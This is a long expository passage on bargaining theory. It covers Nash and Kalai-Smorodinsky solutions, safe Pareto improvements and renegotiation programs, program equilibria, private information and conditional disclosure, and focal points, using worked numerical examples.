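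In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) acknowledges that the program needs reworking because other players can exploit its unconditional fallback. He proposes offering the fallback only to a program that doesn't bargain harder because of the offer. Player 2 would then have no reason to raise her demand, since doing so would lose her the fallback. The repair looks straightforward, but DiGiovanni and colleagues have yet to confirm formally that it works. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but one of those assumptions is not yet fully justified.

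### Why players may refuse to offer more

The outcome (2,2) leaves half of the available 8 units unused, and both players would prefer (4,4). But player 1 has a reason not to add (4,4) to his set. Suppose player 2's program would have accepted (6,2). If player 1 offers only outcomes that give her 2, she gains nothing by rejecting (6,2). If he also offers (4,4), she can reject (6,2) and get 4, which would leave him with 4 instead of 6. Even if she doesn't reject (6,2), the selection rule might pick (4,4) instead.

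Repeated renegotiation doesn't necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that renegotiate for a fixed number of rounds, each starting from the previous round's outcome. If each player believes the other will gradually concede almost everything by the final round, each does best to make only tiny concessions. The outcome improves for both players in every round but may end up arbitrarily close to the Pareto meet minimum. This can happen in any game that has a continuous range of outcomes, isn't zero-sum, and doesn't let both players get their best payoff. So without further assumptions about the players' beliefs, no guarantee above the Pareto meet minimum is possible.

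### The guarantee in the running game

The guarantee depends heavily on where the frontier ends. In the running game, the frontier runs from (8,0) to (0,8), so the Pareto meet minimum is (0,0). If the players' threats lead to (0,−1), renegotiation is only guaranteed to bring them up to (0,0), where player 2 gains 1 and player 1 gains nothing.

| Situation | Payoffs after failure | Pareto meet minimum | Guaranteed payoffs |
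|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier from (6,2) to (2,6) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Running game, Nash's threats | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Running game, minimax punishments | (0.75, 0.6) | (0, 0) | (0.75, 0.6) |
| Territorial dispute | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) |

In the last two rows, the guarantee adds nothing, because both players already do better after failure than they would by giving in completely. The two countries might agree on a lottery, but the theorem doesn't rule out war. The guarantee is most useful when conflict is worse for both sides than surrender. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, where both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

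The guarantee can fall below the minimax levels, which the players could have secured on their own. This happens because DiGiovanni and colleagues define the Pareto meet minimum using every efficient outcome, including those that give a player less than their minimax level. If we counted only the part of the frontier that gives the players at least (0.75, 0.6), the minimum would be (0.75, 0.6), which is better for both than (0, 0).

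But players would then have less reason to offer the higher minimum. Once the programs have led to (0,−1), player 2 can no longer choose the mixture that would have secured her 0.6. She would gain by accepting (8,0), so player 1 might hope that her program accepts it. If he offered her outcomes worth 0.6, she would have a reason to reject (8,0). The concern that stops him from offering (4,4) in the earlier example would therefore apply here too.

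### Open questions about the incentives

DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda lists questions that the Center on Long-Term Risk still wants to answer about when agents would choose safe Pareto improvements. One open problem is the assumption that agents commit simultaneously. Unpublished work at the Center suggests that the main argument may not need this assumption, but an agent that announces its commitment first can influence the others. Advanced AIs might also respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a commitment, not just the commitment itself.

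The assumptions about punishment may also fail if agents rely on crude information about each other. An agent might avoid studying another's program in detail for fear of being exploited, and check only whether it renegotiates at all. If the first agent doesn't renegotiate, it might demand more from agents that do. Player 1 would then lose by having a renegotiation program, even if his program gave nobody a reason to exploit it.

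Player 1 can safely offer a fallback only if he can verify that player 2 would have made the same demands without it. In a program game, he can check this by reading her code, but outside the model it may be much harder. Surrogate goals might avoid this problem. If Bob fully delegates to a program that cares about the token, Alice may only need to verify the change in its goal. But surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

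Even if a safe Pareto improvement doesn't raise anyone's demands directly, agents who expect it to make conflict less costly may start with higher demands. Others would then be reluctant to take part. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might reassure them:

- Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other side didn't take part.
- Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part.

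An agent can meet the first condition but not the second. Suppose it demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but chose that figure because it expected the other side to take part. If it had known the other side would refuse, it would have demanded 50%. The other side loses nothing by taking part, because it faces the 60% demand either way. But if it refuses, the prospect of an improvement has made conflict more likely.

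In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, each player prefers renegotiation if participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs hold. Some researchers think that foreknowledge independence matters too, but DiGiovanni finds the precise argument for this unclear. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported some progress on the conceptual work in its *Summer Update 2026*, but said its very limited capacity was a bottleneck.

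## Where the solution has no value or several

Players would rarely need a guarantee like the Pareto meet minimum if one theory selected the same agreement for all of them. Nash's theorem does this when the feasible set is convex and compact and some feasible point gives both players more than disagreement does. The theorem also assumes one known disagreement point and two players who know each other's preferences.

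### When the product has no useful maximum

Compactness ensures that some feasible point has the largest Nash product. If player 1 could receive any amount while player 2 gained 1, then for every agreement there would be another with a larger product, and the solution would have no value. This can't happen in a game with finitely many actions, because no lottery over outcomes gives a player more than the largest payoff in the payoff table. If the players can also pay each other without limit, the feasible set is unbounded, but the part where each player gets at least their disagreement payoff is still bounded. For example, on the line x + y = 8 with disagreement at (0,0), neither player accepts less than 0, so neither can get more than 8.

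If no agreement helps both players, the largest product of gains is 0. Suppose disagreement gives (0,0), and agreements can give player 1 anything up to 5 but player 2 nothing. Every outcome then has a product of 0, so (5,0) and (0,0) tie. If the disagreement point is on the Pareto frontier, it is the only feasible point that leaves neither player worse off, so the rule selects it.

### Choosing without a shared lottery

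Suppose two players can choose only (3,1) or (1,3), get (0,0) if they disagree, and have no shared lottery. The product of the payoffs is 3 in both outcomes, so Nash's rule selects both. If the players can toss a coin to choose between them, they can get (2,2) on average, which has a product of 4 and is the unique solution.

Convexity is sufficient for a unique solution but not necessary. In the earlier game where each player fights or relinquishes, the feasible set isn't convex if the players have to randomise independently. But with the disagreement point at (0,0), the Nash product is still largest at only one point, (3.125, 3.125).

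The axioms need revision when there are ties. Peitler gives an example with three possible outcomes, (0,0), (1,0.9) and (0.9,1). Nash's symmetry axiom requires equal payoffs here, and only (0,0) has them, so symmetry contradicts efficiency. A weaker axiom requires only that the set of chosen outcomes be symmetric, which lets a rule return both efficient outcomes.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can avoid the tie by wasting payoff. In another of Peitler's examples, each player can get anything from 0 to 1, but at least one of them must get no more than a set limit. If the limit is 1/2, an extension of Nash's rule picks both (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1), while a similar extension of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks (1/2, 1/2). Either player could then gain 1/2 without reducing the other's payoff. If lotteries are allowed, both rules pick (3/4, 3/4).

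Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, question whether a rule should treat such ties as exact. If (3.3, 1.1) is added to the first example, its product of 3.63 exceeds 3, so Nash's rule drops both (3,1) and (1,3). But if the players considered (3,1) and (1,3) hard to compare, a slight improvement on (3,1) is no reason to reject (1,3). A coarse Nash solution can keep both (1,3) and the new outcome. One such solution discards an outcome only if another has a larger weighted product for every weight in a given range, such as 0.4 to 0.6 on player 1. Wider ranges leave more outcomes, and the coarsest solution excludes only outcomes that some other outcome beats for both players. Coarse solutions may describe a real arbitrator's uncertainty well, but two programs still need a single outcome to play.

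*On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Qin, Tan and Wong, 2023) takes the opposite approach and characterises rules that always return a single outcome on certain non-convex domains. These rules maximise one weighted Nash product, then use another to break ties, and so on. In the example with (3,1) and (1,3), equal weights produce a tie, and any weights that break it must favour one of the players, so the method gives up symmetry to return a single outcome.

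Modelling the negotiation doesn't remove the tie either. Herings and Predtetchinski, in *Bargaining with non-convexities*, show that a standard bargaining game still has an equilibrium with immediate agreement when the feasible set isn't convex. But the game may have more than one such equilibrium. Suppose two patient players take turns offering (3,1) or (1,3). If both expect every later round to end in (3,1), player 1 rejects (1,3) and player 2 offers (3,1) to avoid delay. If both expect (1,3) instead, the same reasoning leads them to agree on (1,3).

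### Finite sets of outcomes

Players who can't make binding agreements may have only a few outcomes to choose from. In *Hypothetical Bargaining and Equilibrium Refinement in Non-Cooperative Games*, Radzvilas (2016) describes a game whose pure equilibria pay (10,2), (4,4), (2,10) and (1,1). With (1,1) as the disagreement point, the gains in the other three are (9,1), (3,3) and (1,9), so the product of the gains is 9 in all three, though neither player is indifferent among them.

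Radzvilas proposes counting how many better agreements each player gives up, and choosing the agreement where the two numbers are closest. At (10,2), player 1 gives up none and player 2 gives up two. At (4,4), each gives up one, so the rule picks (4,4). The rule uses only the players' rankings, so it doesn't depend on their units. But adding a near copy of an outcome can change the answer. If (10.1, 1.9) were also available, player 1 would give up two better agreements at (4,4), and (4,4) would tie with (10,2).

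De Jonge's *A new bargaining solution for finite offer spaces* considers automated negotiators with a finite list of possible offers. It treats the choice of how far to concede as an ordinary game, the "concession game", and looks for one of its equilibria. This brings back the problem of equilibrium selection, which also made the disagreement point hard to choose.

### The program game as its own fallback

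The feasible set of the running game meets the solution's conditions because a shared source of random numbers makes it convex and the game has a finite table. The disagreement point is harder to settle, because it is unclear which game the players face if their programs fail to agree.

If talks break down, the players may lose the ability to read each other's code, in which case they play the original game. That game has three equilibria, and Nash's rule gives (5,3), (3,5) or (4.075, 3.925) depending on which one is the fallback. The players may instead still be able to submit programs that read each other, since a breakdown in talks doesn't obviously remove that ability. The fallback is then an equilibrium of the program game.

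This argument is an inference from the folk theorem, not a theorem taken from the literature. Every frontier point that gives player 1 between 0.75 and 7.4 is the outcome of some program equilibrium, so each is as credible a fallback as (A,A) is in the original game. Suppose both players expect (6,2) if talks fail. No other feasible point leaves both at least as well off, so Nash's rule returns (6,2). If they expect (2,6), it returns (2,6). The rule returns whichever frontier point is used as the disagreement point, so it doesn't help the players choose among them. The same is true of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the egalitarian rule and any other rule that never leaves a player worse off than at the disagreement point.

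It may seem odd to call (6,2) a disagreement, since the players could reach it only by coordinating. If disagreement instead means that the programs punish each other, the fallback depends on which punishments the players wrote into them. The minimax mixtures lead to an agreement at (4.075, 3.925), and Nash's threats lead to one at (4.5, 3.5). Programs can enforce either agreement, so the program game doesn't determine which punishments are the right measure of disagreement.

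Esteban and Sákovics's suggestion, to give each player their worst equilibrium payoff if they fail to agree, would restore a single answer. In the program game, these payoffs are 0.75 and 0.6, so the agreement is (4.075, 3.925). This removes the doubt about whether to include the mixed equilibrium, but it still rewards a player for having harmful actions. Suppose player 2 also has D, which gives both players −5. No equilibrium can give her less than 0.6, which limits how often an equilibrium can use D. Player 1's worst equilibrium payoff is then about −2.85, and the agreement is (2.28, 5.72). This is less extreme than the (1.2, 6.8) from the minimax levels, but player 2 still gains almost 1.8 from an action she would never want to take.

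Adding another layer of programs wouldn't narrow the choice. Duclaux and colleagues prove that equilibria in pure actions survive in the program game, and their proof also applies when the underlying game is itself a program game. A game in which programs choose programs would therefore keep all the equilibria of the program game beneath it.

DiGiovanni and colleagues make the closest published argument, which concerns the selection rule that renegotiation programs share. Players can reach the same outcomes under every such rule, so any conflict over the rule becomes a conflict over what their programs accept. This supports the view that another round of programming moves the bargaining problem without solving it, although their result doesn't concern the disagreement point.

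Treutlein meets a related difficulty with agents who cooperate without communicating. They never negotiate, so it is unclear what would count as a failed negotiation. He proves that in his model, any agreement that leaves everyone better off than an ordinary equilibrium can be an equilibrium among agents who treat their own choices as evidence about the others' choices. Such agreements include both Nash's solution and its rivals.

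### Three or more players

Nash's axioms extend to any number of players. The rule then maximises the product of everyone's gains, and it still has one value on a convex, compact set with a fixed disagreement point. But the supporting theory is weaker. Rasmusen (2020) notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that no non-cooperative model of bargaining among many players has become standard. He proposes a model in which each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk of a breakdown. In this model, identical players get equal shares.

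With two players, the threat that helps one player most also hurts the other most, so all equilibrium threats lead to the same agreement. With three players who can pay each other, Nash's rule gives player 1 a third of the total plus a third of 2a − b − c, where a, b and c are the disagreement payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3. Player 1 can raise its payoff by harming player 2 or player 3, and harming player 3 also helps player 2. The players' interests are therefore no longer directly opposed, and the minimax theorem doesn't apply.

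For example, suppose three players can share 12 if they all agree. If they fail, each must aim a weapon at one of the others. Anyone targeted by both others loses 6, and everyone else gets 0. If players 1 and 2 threaten to aim at player 3, and player 3 threatens to aim at player 1, the disagreement point is (0,0,−6), and dividing the gains equally gives (6,6,0). If player 1 aimed at player 2 instead, nobody would face two weapons and player 1 would get only 4. If player 2 aimed at player 1 instead, player 2 would still get 6. Player 3 can't avoid the loss. These threats are therefore an equilibrium, and so are those in which a different pair aims at the remaining player, with agreements (6,0,6) and (0,6,6).

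Harsanyi's construction takes every possible alliance into account, whether or not it forms. In this example, each pair has the same advantage over the remaining player, so averaging over the alliances gives (4,4,4). When the players can't pay each other, the construction can still have several solutions. Harsanyi reportedly suggested that the players choose among them in a second round of bargaining, which again requires a fallback.

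The number of players also affects the solution. In Treutlein's example, three players divide a surplus of 1, but players 1 and 2 have the same utility function, so whatever one gains the other gains too. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives 1/2 to their shared goal and 1/2 to player 3's goal. Nash's rule maximises g × g × (1 − g), where g is the gain to the shared goal, and so picks g = 2/3. Treutlein considers this an advantage because two players have that goal. But it is an advantage only if we can count players in a principled way. If a player could be counted twice by submitting a second program with the same goal, Nash's rule would reward the duplication.

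Even when the Nash point is unique, some group may have a reason to leave the agreement. When the core is empty, as in the game where three players nominate a winner, this is true of every agreement. Treutlein proves that a stable agreement always exists if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions and everyone expects the players outside a departing group to respond with something efficient for themselves. If everyone expects them to play a Nash equilibrium instead, there may be no stable agreement even with such payoffs.

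### Private information

Players who don't know each other's preferences could agree in advance to apply Nash's rule once those preferences are known. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) shows why this can waste some of the surplus.

In their example, a laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier have to share a profit. Only the manufacturer knows whether its components will be old or new, and only the supplier knows which chip it can deliver. Each thinks the other is equally likely to have old or new hardware. The manufacturer is neutral towards risk, while the supplier's utility is the square root of its payment. With disagreement worth nothing, Nash's rule gives the supplier a third of any known profit. The table compares this with two rules for private information (all amounts in millions of dollars):

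| Components and chip | Profit | Supplier's payment, Nash in each state | Harsanyi and Selten | Myerson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, old | 12 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Old, new | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| New, old | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| New, new | 15 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

If Nash's rule applies in each state, a supplier with an old chip gets either 4 or 3, depending on the manufacturer's components, and a supplier with a new chip gets either 4 or 5. A risk-averse supplier would prefer the payments in the last column, which give it the average, 3.5 or 4.5, for certain. The manufacturer is indifferent because it pays 4 on average under either contract, whichever components it has. Nash's rule divides each profit efficiently once it is known, but it does not insure the supplier beforehand.

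Harsanyi and Selten (1972) and Myerson (1984) both extended Nash's axioms to avoid this kind of waste. A player's type is what that player privately knows, such as which chip the supplier has. Harsanyi and Selten calculate each type's expected utility, raise it to the power of that type's probability, and maximise the product over all types of both players. In the example, this pays the supplier 4 in every state. Myerson's solution is a contract that is both efficient and equitable after a suitable rescaling of each type's expected utility. Here it gives the supplier a third of the profit the supplier expects given its chip, so a supplier with a new chip earns more than one with an old chip.

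Two reasonable extensions of the same rule disagree, and each is better for one type of supplier. De Clippel and colleagues try to decide between them with a bargaining procedure. Each player proposes a contract, then privately decides whether to be open to the other's proposal or insist on their own. If neither insists, a coin toss picks one of the two contracts. If only one insists, that player's contract usually prevails, with some risk of a breakdown. If both insist, they get nothing. With full information, the equilibria in which nobody insists approach Nash's solution as the risk of breakdown approaches zero. With private information, de Clippel and colleagues find that the efficient limits of these equilibria are Myerson solutions, under mild conditions that the laptop example meets.

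That is good evidence for Myerson's extension when the relevant facts become public before the players carry out the contract. It doesn't settle how to treat threats, because in every state of the model both players get 0 if they disagree. De Clippel and colleagues point to Kalai and Kalai's work on threats with private information, but that work requires transferable utility, and they know of no version that doesn't.

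### Disclosing information only to a cooperative program

Sometimes each side would lose too much by revealing what it knows. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example in which country 1 offers country 2 a share of a territory and a refusal means war. Country 2's army may be weak or strong. For illustration, suppose that a weak army wins with probability 0.3 and a strong one with probability 0.7, that the territory is worth 1, and that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 then accepts 0.2 if its army is weak but needs 0.6 if it is strong. If country 1 thinks the chance of a strong army is 1/4, it expects 0.65 from offering 0.2 and only 0.4 from offering 0.6. It therefore offers 0.2, which leads to war whenever the army is strong.

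Country 2 could invite inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. The chance of a better offer may not be worth that exposure. So the countries can go to war even though both could prove the truth.

Programs can make disclosure conditional. DiGiovanni and Clifton's players submit programs that work as follows:

1. Check whether the other program is the expected one.
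2. If it is, reveal this player's private information and carry out the agreed actions, which can depend on what both sides reveal.
3. If it isn't, reveal nothing to the other player and carry out a punishment.

Country 2's program would therefore reveal its weak point only to a program that won't attack it. Keeping the information secret in the third step matters because a punishment may work only if the deviator doesn't know the punisher's type. The disclosures must also be verifiable, so that a weak army can't pass as a strong one.

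DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these programs. In equilibrium, the programs can produce any feasible payoffs that give each type at least what it could secure against the others' punishment. A mediator relying on unverified reports couldn't achieve some of these payoffs, because some player would gain by lying. DiGiovanni and Clifton also give versions of the programs that simulate each other instead of comparing text, but these form only an approximate equilibrium.

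Conditional disclosure can thus prevent a war that neither side wanted, but it also enlarges the set of possible agreements. In the laptop example, every type gets zero from disagreement and a positive payoff from each of the three contracts. If the firms could use such programs, they could enforce any of the three, including the one that wastes the chance to insure the supplier.

### Nash's rule as a focal point

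If many agreements are equilibria, the players may still coordinate on one because it stands out. Thomas Schelling made these focal points famous, and Treutlein argues that Nash's solution could be a focal point for agents who can't communicate. Each agent would look for a simple rule with plausible axioms, and expect similar agents to find the same one. Nash's rule is easy to state, and several sets of axioms and models of bargaining support it. Treutlein finds the axioms for the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule more contrived when there are more than two players.

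Treutlein also reports that online searches for scholarly work consistently found more than ten times as many papers on Nash's solution. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Nash's rule came first and bears a famous name, as he acknowledges, and agents with a different history might have started elsewhere. He replies that a rule as simple as maximising a product would probably be discovered early anyway. His argument rests on a judgement about what similar agents would find plausible, and he does not prove that they would coordinate.

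In the running game, (C,C) also stands out as an agreement because it gives both players 4 with a single action and needs no lottery. The three calculated agreements, (4.075, 3.925), (4.5, 3.5) and (5,3), are harder to find. Multiplying player 2's payoffs by ten would make the two payoffs at (C,C) unequal, but it would still be the only cell on the frontier where both players choose the same action.

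Experiments also suggest that people don't simply look for the largest Nash product. Radzvilas discusses a game in which two people who can't communicate each choose one of three options, which pay (5,6), (6,5) and (5,5) if they match and nothing otherwise. Nash's rule never picks (5,5), whichever of the mixed equilibria serves as the disagreement point, yet about 90% of people chose it. This may be sensible, because two people who aim for the unequal outcomes might pick different ones, so the equal option is safer because it stands out.

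That explanation doesn't cover a second game, in which the third option gives (7,5). This option is the unique Nash solution relative to every mixed equilibrium, but only about a third of people chose it. Radzvilas takes this as a sign that people care how the gains are distributed. The results count against assuming that a rule is focal because theorists favour it. They don't show what transparent programs would do, since the subjects were people with no way to enforce an agreement.

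The first of these games also shows that a focal rule needs a focal disagreement point. Nash's rule selects (5,6) if the disagreement point is the mixed equilibrium in which both players use only the first and third options, but (6,5) if it is the one in which they use only the second and third. Two players who both found Nash's rule obvious could therefore still fail to match, because they might apply it from different disagreement points.

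Programs that agree on the final payoffs must also agree on how to produce them. In the running game, one way to reach (4.5, 3.5) is to play (A,C) with probability 1/8 and (C,C) otherwise. Another is to play (A,C) with probability 9/16 and (C,A) otherwise. Suppose player 1's program uses the first lottery and player 2's uses the second, both play (A,C) when a shared random number is low, and neither checks the other's code. Player 1 then plays C whenever the number is above 1/8, and player 2 plays A whenever it is above 9/16. Their expected payoffs are (2.75, 5.25), although both programs were designed to reach (4.5, 3.5).
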